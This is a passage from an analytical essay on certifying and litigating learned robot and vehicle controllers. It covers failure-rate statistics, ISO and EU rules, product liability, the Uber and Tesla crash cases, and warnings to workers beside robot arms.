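$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

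After $n$ hours without a failure, the assessor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below $3/n$. Showing that an arm has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes about 3 million failure-free hours, which is about 340 years for one arm running day and night, or nearly three and a half years for a hundred arms. Showing that it meets the limit KEBA cites would take 6.8 million hours, or about 770 years for one arm.

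A single failure during the test raises the 3 million hours to 4.7 million. Even an arm that fails once in ten million hours, ten times better than required, has a 26 per cent chance of failing before the 3 million hours are up.

The formula also depends on assumptions that are hard to meet. The hours have to be independent and resemble later use. A hundred arms in a warehouse where nobody wears reflective clothing could complete all 3 million hours without encountering a reflective sleeve. The failure rate has to be constant, but it may rise in winter when staff put on high-visibility jackets. And somebody has to notice every dangerous failure. If the detector misjudges a distance while the worker is out of reach, nobody is hurt, and the error goes uncounted unless another sensor recorded the true distance.

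The controller has to stay the same too. If the maker retrains the detector after 2 million hours, the count strictly starts again, because new parameters can change the output for any image. Engineers could keep the old hours if they showed that the change did not affect safety, but this is difficult with a network they cannot trace. Three and a half years is longer than Physical Intelligence took to get from π0 to π0.7. Makers can't refuse to update, either. Van der Zwaan, of the software-testing company Solid Sands, points out that makers used to qualify their programming tools once and then avoid changes, which no longer works when security threats require regular patches. Solid Sands sells tests for repeated qualification, but the point about patches is hard to dispute.

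Staged tests need far fewer hours because they can repeat a rare condition many times. If the detector makes no mistakes in 3,000 staged hand-overs to people in reflective sleeves, the same formula puts its error rate below one in 1,000 such hand-overs. If one real hand-over in 500 involves a reflective sleeve, this cause accounts for at most one error in 500,000 hand-overs. The weakness of staged tests is that they cover only the conditions someone has thought to test.

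### Identical copies and separate learners

Regulators normally test a few specimens and approve the whole type. This still works for frozen copies of a learned controller because they all have the same parameters. Hours of testing on one arm count for the others, provided that their cameras and calibration are also alike. However, the copies also share any mistakes.

Now suppose each arm keeps learning from the people it works with. After a month, no two arms have the same parameters. Hours on one arm no longer count for the others, so each would need 3 million hours of its own, and it would have changed again long before it completed them.

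If 59 arms chosen at random from a large fleet all pass a short test, an inspector can still be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the fleet would pass it, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. But in a fleet of 1,000, that means about 50 arms could fail. A worker who stands beside the same arm every day needs to know whether that arm is one of them, which the sample does not show, and the result holds only for the day of the test.

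The example classification in the report from the Bureau of Indian Standards avoids this problem. AI that forms part of a safety function, or can affect one, may learn only during development. AI may learn in operation only if engineers have separated it from the safety function so that it has no effect there. A maker can still use the experience of every arm by collecting the data, retraining one controller centrally and sending the same version to all of them. Sampling then works for each version, although the count restarts with each new one.

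### What an authority could do with the code

The ISO/IEC report gives a technical reason for Vecellio Segate and Daly's objection that publishing a robot's code provides only formal transparency. It compares a model without its parameters to a compiler or a basic software library, which contains little information about what the finished application is for. If a maker trains the same code on recordings from two warehouses, it gets two detectors. One may misjudge the sleeve and the other may not, and nobody could tell from the code which one does. An authority that has only the code therefore knows almost nothing about whether the arm will slow down.

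But an authority can check a network without reading its parameters. With the code, the parameters and a computer to run them on, it can try the network on images the maker did not choose and confirm that the version on sale is the one that passed the tests. If it also has the training data, it can search them for examples of reflective clothing. It can read the conventional code around the network to find out, for example, whether a report of "nobody near" switches off a speed limit. Giving this material to an authority rather than the public also protects trade secrets.

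There is therefore a good case for disclosure to authorities, as long as they get something they can run. The Machinery Regulation lets national authorities demand the source code or programming logic of safety software if they need it to check compliance. Those terms do not clearly cover parameters or training data.

### Driverless vehicles

Lawmakers have gone further with vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles. As a compromise on disclosure, the manufacturer keeps possession of its confidential safety analysis but must open it to inspection, for instance at its own engineering site, and retain it for ten years after production ends.

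The regulation also requires the manufacturer to explain the automated driving system (ADS) by listing every input and describing "how each variable affects the ADS behaviour". An engineer can do this for a reading from a rain sensor. For a camera image that goes into a neural network, an honest description would be either vague or unmanageably long. Officials also spot-check that the safety argument is understandable and logical. The regulation does not ban systems that keep learning, but for such a system the manufacturer must document how it processes the data.

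Most of the regulation deals with behaviour. The manufacturer first declares an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive, such as a certain area, road type, time of day and weather. The vehicle must detect when it reaches the edge of these conditions and stop safely. Limiting the system to these conditions reduces the number of situations that anyone has to test.

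Authorities then test the vehicle in scenarios. At up to 60 kilometres an hour, it must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If the pedestrian was hidden from view, it must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 kilometres an hour. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder to build a vehicle that passes only the tests its maker expects. Simulations may supplement these tests but not replace them. The tests must also confirm that the vehicle "does not show unpredictable behaviour", which no finite set of scenarios can fully establish.

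After sale, the manufacturer must notify authorities without delay of any crash that happens while the system is driving and causes serious damage or leaves someone needing medical help. It must report certain other problems, such as driving outside the declared conditions, within a month, and must report on the system's overall safety every year.

So much is left until after sale because testing alone would take too long. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests a target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. Showing this by testing alone would take 30 million hours without a death. The approval scheme has limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU, and a fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving eight hours a day would need almost seven years to cover those hours. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift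 the limit, starting with cars that park themselves at very low speed. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, is planning for approvals in unlimited numbers from around 2027, but assumes they will still cover only specific uses in limited environments.

Eriksson treats behaviour that emerges on the open road as its own form of opacity, and concludes that the regulation leaves the uncertainty unresolved at approval. On-road testing and monitoring after sale remove the boundary between trying a vehicle out and putting it into service, and the public become subjects in a growing laboratory. This description fits, because if it takes 30 million hours on the road to show that a vehicle is safe enough, those hours are a test even if the vehicle has already been certified.

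The best reply is that no approval procedure could have resolved the uncertainty beforehand. *Mutual Benefit* calls testing on real roads irreplaceable because simulations cannot cover everything that happens there. Regulators accept similar uncertainty with medicines, since a trial with a few thousand patients will miss a side effect that strikes one person in 100,000. Keeping driverless vehicles off the road could also lead to avoidable deaths if they turn out to be safer than human drivers. About 20,000 people die on the EU's roads every year, according to *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, an opinion piece from the European Transport Safety Council. On this view, the experiment needs limits, and the regulation restricts where the vehicles drive and requires manufacturers to report what goes wrong.

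This reply justifies letting a limited number of vehicles onto the road, but it doesn't fully answer Eriksson. Unlike a patient who agrees to take a new medicine, a pedestrian has not agreed to anything. People who share the road with these vehicles should at least be able to see the results of the experiment, but the manufacturers' reports go to authorities and the Commission, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish them. ETSC wants an EU agency that would collect data on automated driving, investigate serious collisions independently and publish what it finds.

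### What the robot standards ask for

Industrial robots have no equivalent set of prescribed scenarios. Their main standard is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace. The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the ground that only an application can be collaborative. An arm that is safe handing over cushions may be dangerous handing over knives.

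The 2011 edition of Part 1 required a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, says that Part 2 gives each function a default *performance level*, a grade from a to e for how reliably the control system must carry it out. An emergency stop needs level c. The mandatory reduced-speed function, which keeps the arm at or below 0.25 metres per second, needs level d. Designers can depart from these defaults if they do a fuller risk assessment. Robots that may touch people must also stay within force and pressure limits, which distinguish between trapping a hand and pushing an arm aside.

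The warehouse arm hit the worker at more than three times the reduced speed because it relied on the learned detector to slow down. An assessor would have to decide whether that detector meets level d, and ISO 10218 offers little help. None of Part 1's headings mentions AI or machine learning, and the software-safety company Validas notes that the standard leaves software to other standards. A 19-page annex recommends ways to check a design, such as practical tests and reviews of circuit diagrams, but a circuit diagram of the arm would not show how the detector responds to a shiny sleeve.

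In September 2026 the EU listed the new edition as an official standard, so a maker who follows it can presume that a robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But the listing is under the old Machinery Directive, as IBF Solutions reports, and the arm in the example went on sale after the Machinery Regulation had replaced that directive.

ISO and IEC deal with AI in separate documents. Their 2024 report notes that some safety standards expressly forbid AI, and it sorts AI components into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I components under existing safety standards. Class II components also need additional methods, such as further testing, to make up for gaps in those standards. For Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently. According to the report, deep neural networks are likely to fall mostly into Class II or III, so the maker of the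 detector would have to show that it belongs in Class II. Alternatively, the maker could guard the arm with a safety function that uses no AI, such as a conventional speed limiter, which an assessor can trace in the traditional way.

The report informs engineers but does not set requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, that will set them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. These requirements cover AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series, which will address unpredictable behaviour and the difficulty of verifying AI decisions. The series was unfinished in April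 2026, when the comment period closed on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples.

### Succeeding for the right reasons

Suppose two detectors pass the same 3,000 staged hand-overs. One estimates distance from the size and position of the person's hand. The other estimates it from how much of a yellow line painted across the test floor is covered by the person's feet. Their scores are identical and would stay identical over another 3 million hours on the same floor, but only the first detector would work in a warehouse without the line.

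An explanation can expose the difference. If a saliency map is bright around the line, the assessor can cover the line with grey tape and repeat the test. This addresses the assumption that test conditions resemble later use, which more hours of testing in the same place cannot do. The explanation also helps when the maker changes the floor, the lamps or the uniforms, because it gives the assessor some idea of which changes matter and which tests to repeat.

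An explanation does not provide a failure rate. The explanation "It goes by the hand" could be true of a detector that fails once in a thousand hand-overs or once in a million. It may also misstate how the detector works, and an assessor who believed it might skip the test that would have revealed the fault.

Assessors should therefore use explanations to choose tests and base approval on the test results. If the maker of the warehouse arm had found that its detector located people by the contrast between a dull sleeve and a bright parcel, the assessor would have had good reason to test the detector with a shiny sleeve.

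## Explanation for courts after an injury

Suppose the arm passes its assessment, goes on sale and breaks the worker's wrist. The worker may get some money without anyone explaining why the arm did it. Many countries have workplace injury insurance that pays for treatment and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, the law often stops employees from suing their employer. They can usually still sue the machine's maker, for instance over pain and suffering that the insurance doesn't cover.

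The insurer may sue the maker too, because an insurer that has paid can often take over the injured person's claim. It can afford an expert, and it may see many more similar accidents than the worker does.

### What the worker has to prove

In a negligence claim, the worker has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Here the duty is easy to establish, an X-ray can prove the injury, and the kind of harm was foreseeable. Breach is harder to prove because the worker has to name something a careful company would have done differently. With a written program, that might be adding a missing condition. A learned detector has no faulty line of code, so the worker has to ask how the company trained and tested it, and whether leaving out reflective clothing was careless.

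Proving causation then raises a problem that doesn't arise with ordinary code. The worker must show that the detector would have judged the distance correctly if the maker had added pictures of reflective sleeves to the training data. Engineers can't determine this by inspecting the existing network. They would have to train a new one with the extra pictures and test it, and the maker could object that another training run might have turned out differently.

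Under product liability the worker has to show a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The maker can still argue that one mistake in several thousand hand-overs doesn't make a detector defective. It can also suggest other causes. Vecellio Segate and Daly say that poor lighting, damaged sensors and bad internet connections can cause robots to misread their surroundings, and the warehouse would be responsible for some of these.

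### Proving a defect without an explanation

These difficulties suggest a pessimistic argument:

1. The worker must prove that a defect in the arm caused the injury.
2. To do so, the worker must show why the controller chose 0.9 metres per second.
3. Nobody can show why a learned controller chose a particular speed.
4. The worker will therefore lose.

The third step is exaggerated. Engineers who have the recorded inputs can run the controller again with the correct distance, which in the example gives 0.3 metres per second. But they may never find out why the detector misread the sleeve.

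A court can find a robot defective without knowing why it moved as it did. In EU law a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can decide that a robot arm lacks it if the arm swings at 0.9 metres per second towards someone 40 centimetres away. Buiten and colleagues likewise think that a court may not always need to know exactly what happened inside a system to attribute liability. It can ask whether the producer tested the system adequately for the setting and marketed it responsibly.

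Causation may need no more than the speed. At 0.3 metres per second, the arm would have carried a ninth of the energy. Suppose tests show that a collision like this one breaks a wrist 20 per cent of the time at the higher speed and 2 per cent of the time at the lower one. If every wrist that breaks at the lower speed would also break at the higher one, the probability that the extra speed made the difference is

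$$\frac{0.20 - 0.02}{0.20} = 90\%$$

This is well above "more likely than not", the standard in British and Irish civil courts. If wrists broke 12 per cent of the time at the lower speed, the probability would be 40 per cent and the worker would not meet the standard. The neural network is equally opaque in both cases, so the outcome depends on how often wrists break at the lower speed.

European courts already accept such indirect proof. Mondaq describes two rulings by the Court of Justice. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the court held that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators could count as defective if they belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the device in a particular patient was faulty. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), it allowed national courts to infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine was defective and had caused an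 illness, even without scientific consensus.

Both cases concerned medical products, and people expect more safety from a pacemaker than from most machines. But the reasoning in *Boston Scientific* applies even better to frozen controllers, because frozen copies of a detector share every mistake, while pacemakers from one batch may differ slightly. The inference from one unit to another is much weaker for arms that have each kept learning separately.

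Courts limit inferences of negligence. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports on a Florida case in which a motorcyclist's passenger was hurt when the bike tipped over. An appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told jurors that they could infer negligence unless the motorcyclist proved otherwise.

The pessimistic argument is more convincing when the movement looks ordinary. If the arm had turned left at 0.2 metres per second and knocked a box onto the worker's foot, nobody could tell from the movement alone that anything was wrong, because the arm might have been avoiding another person. A court would then need to know what the arm had detected, and perhaps why it turned.

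### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has rewritten its product liability law partly because of such problems. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. As first published, it covered only products marketed after that date, while the old directive covered only those marketed before it, so neither covered products marketed on the day itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". The new rules apply to the warehouse arm because it went on sale after 20 January 2027.

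A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to bring into force by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but the worker normally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

Software now expressly counts as a product, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If a separate company trained the detector, the worker can sue that company but doesn't have to, because the arm's maker is liable for defective components it built into the arm. If both companies are liable for the same damage, the worker can collect the whole sum from either.

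This shifts the need for an explanation from the worker to the two companies, which can argue afterwards about whether the detector or the speed controller failed. They have the engineers and the parameters to settle it. The detector company can escape liability if it proves that the defect came from the arm's design or from the arm maker's instructions, for example if the arm maker had specified that everyone would wear plain sleeves.

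In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider all the circumstances, including its foreseeable use and whether it can keep learning after sale. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as a person detector's is, the court must also consider any failure to do so. The European Union adds in the recitals that foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration by machine users, and that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker therefore couldn't rely on a line about reflective clothing on page 80 of the manual.

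Under another of the European Union's recitals, a company whose design lets a machine start behaving in unexpected ways stays liable for any harm that results. Vecellio Segate and Daly wanted regulators to share the burden for such machines, but the EU has left it with the maker. Recitals don't bind courts as articles do, but judges use them to interpret the articles.

### Getting hold of the evidence

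A worker who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. A medical report and a colleague's account of the arm's usual speed would probably be enough. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

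According to the recitals, the evidence can include new documents that the defendant compiles from what it already has. A court could therefore ask for a table of every distance reading from that afternoon. It is less clear whether the court could require the maker to rerun the controller with a different distance, since that would be an experiment. The worker's own expert could run it if the maker handed over the inputs and the right version of the software.

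The order covers only evidence that the maker has. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on safety decisions for one year, but the worker has three years to sue. Those three years start when the worker knew or should have known of the injury, the defect and whom to sue. If the worker's lawyer waits 18 months to request the record, the maker may have lawfully deleted it.

If the evidence is missing or too hard to understand, the court may have to presume what the worker can't prove:

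| What the worker shows | What the court presumes | How this might happen with the arm |
|---|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence it had to disclose | A defect | The maker withholds the log |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The arm can't record the safety data that the Machinery Regulation requires |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect | The arm strikes someone at 0.9 metres per second during a routine hand-over |
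| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | The arm moves too fast near people, and a bone breaks |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Experts study the detector and can't explain its error |

The maker can rebut any of these. It would probably dispute that there was an obvious malfunction, because the European Union's example of one is a glass bottle that explodes, and 0.9 metres per second is a normal speed for the arm when nobody is near.

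The rule in the last row was written for opaque systems, and it makes a network that nobody can explain a problem for the company that sold it. It applies even if the maker has disclosed everything. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of difficulty, along with causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The worker has to argue that proof is excessively difficult but doesn't have to prove the difficulty.

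The worker still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. That requirement lowers the standard of proof in countries where courts normally demand a high degree of probability, but it may make little difference in Ireland, where the ordinary standard is already "more likely than not".

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The new directive keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects, but the maker must prove that the defect was undiscoverable. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so the maker can't rely on its own ignorance. If the maker still controls the product after sale, for instance because it can send out updates, knowledge from that period counts too.

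This defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, even without knowing its cause. Engineers may never learn why the detector placed a reflective sleeve two metres away, but anyone could have found that it did by testing it on a dummy wearing one. The American car tests with reflective strips were public by 2025, so the maker also had reason to run such a test.

The defence is more likely to succeed if the error occurs only under a rare combination of conditions, such as a certain sleeve, low winter sun and a wet floor. The maker would argue that no feasible set of tests would have included that combination. The worker could reply that the arm's top speed near people was itself a defect, which anyone could have discovered. Member states may keep existing national rules that exclude the defence. They may also introduce new ones for specific categories of product if this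 is proportionate and serves the public interest, so a country could deny the defence to makers of robots that learn.

### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

None of this helps someone who sues the warehouse for negligence. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims. Unlike product liability, it depended on fault, as the think tank cep explains. According to a recital of the proposal reproduced by EU Monitor, the opacity and autonomous behaviour of certain AI systems may make fault and causation excessively difficult or even impossible to prove. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI did.

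The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National courts will have to rely on national rules. According to an earlier document published by the Council of the European Union, judges might adapt those rules from case to case to reach a fair result, and businesses would find it hard to predict and insure their liability.

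In countries where employees can't sue their employer, the worker with the broken wrist loses little from the withdrawal, but a courier hit by the same robot arm while visiting the warehouse loses more.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2018) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, was relying on Uber for data on how the car had been operating. The board published its findings in November 2019.

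According to the logs, the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between labels several times. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't provided for people crossing away from a marked crossing. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it did not detect that she was moving across the road. It detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid false alarms. The safety driver, who should have intervened, was looking at a phone.

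The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. It reached these conclusions without finding out why a neural network might classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. A record of the system's labels was enough, because the worst decisions came afterwards, from rules that people had written. One of these rules was the one-second delay, and the engineer who chose it could be asked why.

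The investigators could do this because the car's software worked in stages and passed a readable label from one stage to the next. A model like π0.7 turns images into movements without producing such labels. Its log would contain the images and the commands, but the step between them would be unreadable. The warehouse arm is closer to the Uber car because its detector reports a distance. A good log would show that the distance was wrong, but not why. Uber settled with the woman's husband and daughter within two weeks, so no civil jury had to decide the case on this evidence.

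### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury in Miami decided a similar dispute in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot switched on. He had pressed the accelerator and was travelling at 62 miles an hour when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was badly injured.

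The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes what the car recorded. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but it gave no audible warning and never used its emergency brakes. The log records that Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, but not why.

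The plaintiffs couldn't give the reason either. One of their experts, Alan Moore, acknowledged that he had never said conclusively that the emergency brakes should have engaged. Another, Mary Cummings, conceded that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot. Someone who believed the pessimistic argument would have expected the plaintiffs to lose.

The jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable, and Electrek (2026) reports an award of $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. American juries don't give reasons, so nobody can be sure what persuaded this one. But much of the plaintiffs' case concerned decisions made by people at Tesla, which a jury can judge without understanding a neural network. According to the manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch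 it on elsewhere. In three months the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, after which McGee could often restore Autopilot by stopping, shifting into Park and then back into Drive.

Fortune (2025) reported that the judge had dismissed a claim of defective manufacturing before the trial. Such a claim normally means that one item departed from the maker's design, like a car with a cracked brake disc, so it poorly fits software that is the same in every car. The worker in the warehouse case would also do better to challenge the detector's design and testing than to look for a fault in one copy.

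### The missing snapshot

The best evidence in the Florida case nearly didn't reach the jury. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, describe a "collision snapshot" that contained what the cameras had detected. The car sent it to Tesla's servers moments after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. For years, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the data. In October 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the deleted snapshot in a copy of the data from the car's computer, and confirmation that Tesla had received it. A Tesla engineer testified that someone had probably deleted the company's central copy. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

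Both sides used the snapshot, which showed the car detecting a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles an hour, those distances left roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs' lawyer said that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer said that the snapshot proved McGee had had time to react, and McGee accepted that an attentive driver would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds, away. With the detections established, the jury still had to decide who should have acted on them.

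Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had held back the data on purpose, but made the company pay what the plaintiffs had spent to recover them. Tesla's lawyer told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". Intent might not have come up under the new EU directive, which requires a court to presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, and makes no exception for inadequate searches.

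In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company, lists the case as pending. The Chamber argues that carmakers should have no duty to adopt non-standard features. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. If the appeal succeeds on either ground, the law on damages or design may change, but the snapshot will still be the best account of what the car detected.

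Records can also clear a maker. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in which a car hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

### Whether presumptions give makers a reason to explain

If a maker will probably lose by saying nothing, it has a reason to explain. The European Union relies on this reasoning in the recitals, where it describes the presumption of a defect as an incentive to disclose information. A maker that thinks only of money will explain if

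$$(p_s - p_e)\,L > c$$

where $p_s$ is the probability of losing if it stays silent, $p_e$ the probability of losing if it explains, $L$ the damages and $c$ the cost of producing the explanation. Suppose the worker claims €40,000, and an explanation would cut the maker's chance of losing from 90 to 40 per cent. The explanation is then worth €20,000 to the maker. If it costs €50,000 in engineers' time, the maker will stay silent and pay.

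That changes when many arms share one detector. If twenty people sue over similar accidents and one explanation serves for all the cases, it is worth €400,000. The new directive also makes an explanation more valuable. Under its recitals, a court should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, so a maker that accepts losing one case by default may lose the others too.

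The maker has this incentive only if the truth helps its case. If the honest explanation is "we never tested the detector on reflective fabric", the maker will lose whether it explains or stays silent, and may prefer a confidential settlement. The incentive also rewards explanations that convince a court, whether or not they are faithful. Saliency maps that look plausible but show nothing about the network would be very persuasive to a judge who had never heard of the randomisation test. Courts will need experts who can rerun the controller and check the explanation.

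Another weakness is that a maker can avoid the penalty for withholding evidence by not collecting any, except where the law requires a log. The presumption for excessive difficulty partly addresses this, because a maker without records will find it hard to rebut. But the worker must first show that a defect is likely, which is also harder without records.

Delay can also weaken the incentive. In another Florida case over a fatal crash, which did not concern a learned controller, a court ordered Tesla in September and November 2023 to hand over test records. According to CleanTechnica (2025), the company produced 123,000 pages in July 2025, and in October the judge sanctioned it for deliberately disregarding the orders. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reported that the format made the documents "virtually useless to the plaintiffs". An EU court could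 have asked for a usable format from the start, but it too would have had to notice that records were missing.

Buiten and colleagues suggest a stronger incentive. A court could ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a more explainable design and, if so, treat the failure to choose it as support for finding the product defective. The maker of the arm would then have to justify a detector that outputs a distance and keeps no image, even if nobody could prove what the image would have shown. This test would apply even to companies that avoid collecting evidence. It would be fair only if the more explainable arm could do the job about as well.

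## Explanation for workers beside the machine

Back at work, the injured worker needs two kinds of explanation. To keep a hand out of the way, the worker has to know what the robot arm will do in the next second or so. A lamp can warn of the movement, but there is no time to read a page of reasons. To object to an unfair workload, the worker has to understand how the warehouse's software has set the pace, shared out shifts and monitored performance over several weeks, which a lamp can't explain.

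### Warning of the next movement

People usually take about a quarter of a second to react to a light. If pulling a hand clear takes another half second, the arm has to be at least this far away when the warning comes:

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{react}} + t_{\text{move}}) = 0.9 \times (0.25 + 0.5) \approx 0.68\ \text{m}$$

The worker was 40 centimetres away, so a warning at the start of the movement would have come about 0.3 seconds too late. At the usual speed of 0.2 metres per second, a distance of 15 centimetres would have been enough.

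A spoken reason is much slower. People speak at roughly two and a half words a second, so "Speeding up because the nearest person is two metres away" takes four seconds to say, and the arm would have hit the worker after about one word. Speech is better for messages that leave workers time to act, such as an announcement that the arm is about to restart after a break.

A lamp on the arm can change colour with the commanded speed. People notice it without looking straight at it, but they must first learn what the colours mean. A projector can draw the planned path on the table or floor, as long as no parcel or person blocks the beam.

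The movement itself can also be a signal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a movement *legible* if someone watching can quickly tell where it is going. They score a path $\xi$ towards a goal $G^*$ by

$$L(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the observer assigns to the correct goal after seeing the path up to time $t$, and $f$ gives more weight to early moments. Suppose an arm could be reaching for either of two neighbouring boxes, and an observer guesses at three moments with weights 3, 2 and 1. On a straight path, the probability of the correct box might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives a score of 0.6. If the arm first swings out to the side of the correct box, its goal becomes obvious sooner. The probabilities might then be 0.7,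 0.9 and 1, which raises the score to about 0.82.

The worker already knew where the arm was going, because it was handing over a parcel, but was surprised by its speed. Legible motion would therefore not have prevented the wrist injury. A lamp driven by the commanded speed would have signaled how fast the arm was moving, without relying on the faulty detector.

But the lamp would still have to give the worker 0.75 seconds of warning, which is difficult with a controller like π0.7 because it replaces its plan at least every half second. For the same reason, a projector that shows the whole plan may show movements that never happen. Engineers could add ordinary code that lights the lamp and delays any fast movement by half a second. The arm would then act on camera images that are half a second older, so the code should also cancel the movement if a newer plan differs.

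Robots can also misinterpret workers' actions. Vecellio Segate and Daly list miscommunication between people and robots among the causes of accidents, and note that a robot needs the right parameters to treat a person's intervention as a correction rather than noise. Without them, a robot arm may push back when a worker pushes it away.

### What people learn from a robot's signals

In the laboratory, seeing a robot's planned path helps people predict its movements. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm's planned movements would hit blocks on a table. Participants were 16 per cent more accurate and took 62 per cent less time with a headset that drew the movement over their view of the real arm than with the next best display. However, they only had to judge collisions,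 whereas the warehouse worker also has to take a parcel.

The Machinery Regulation mentions the reasons for a robot's actions only as an example of what it should communicate, but an experiment with cars suggests these reasons matter. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator that sometimes braked by itself. People drove poorly when messages gave only the action, such as "The car is braking", but they drove better with messages that gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and preferred them. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but felt worse about it. A robot maker that chose messages by asking workers which they preferred might therefore reject the safest ones.

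The timing of an explanation affects trust. In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) had 32 people ride in a simulated automated car that explained its actions beforehand, explained them afterwards, gave no explanation, or asked for approval. People trusted the car more when the explanation came before the action, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ. Advance explanations seem to require little effort from people, at least when they are only sitting in a car.

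None of these experiments counted injuries, and higher trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it.

### Relying on a robot that is wrong

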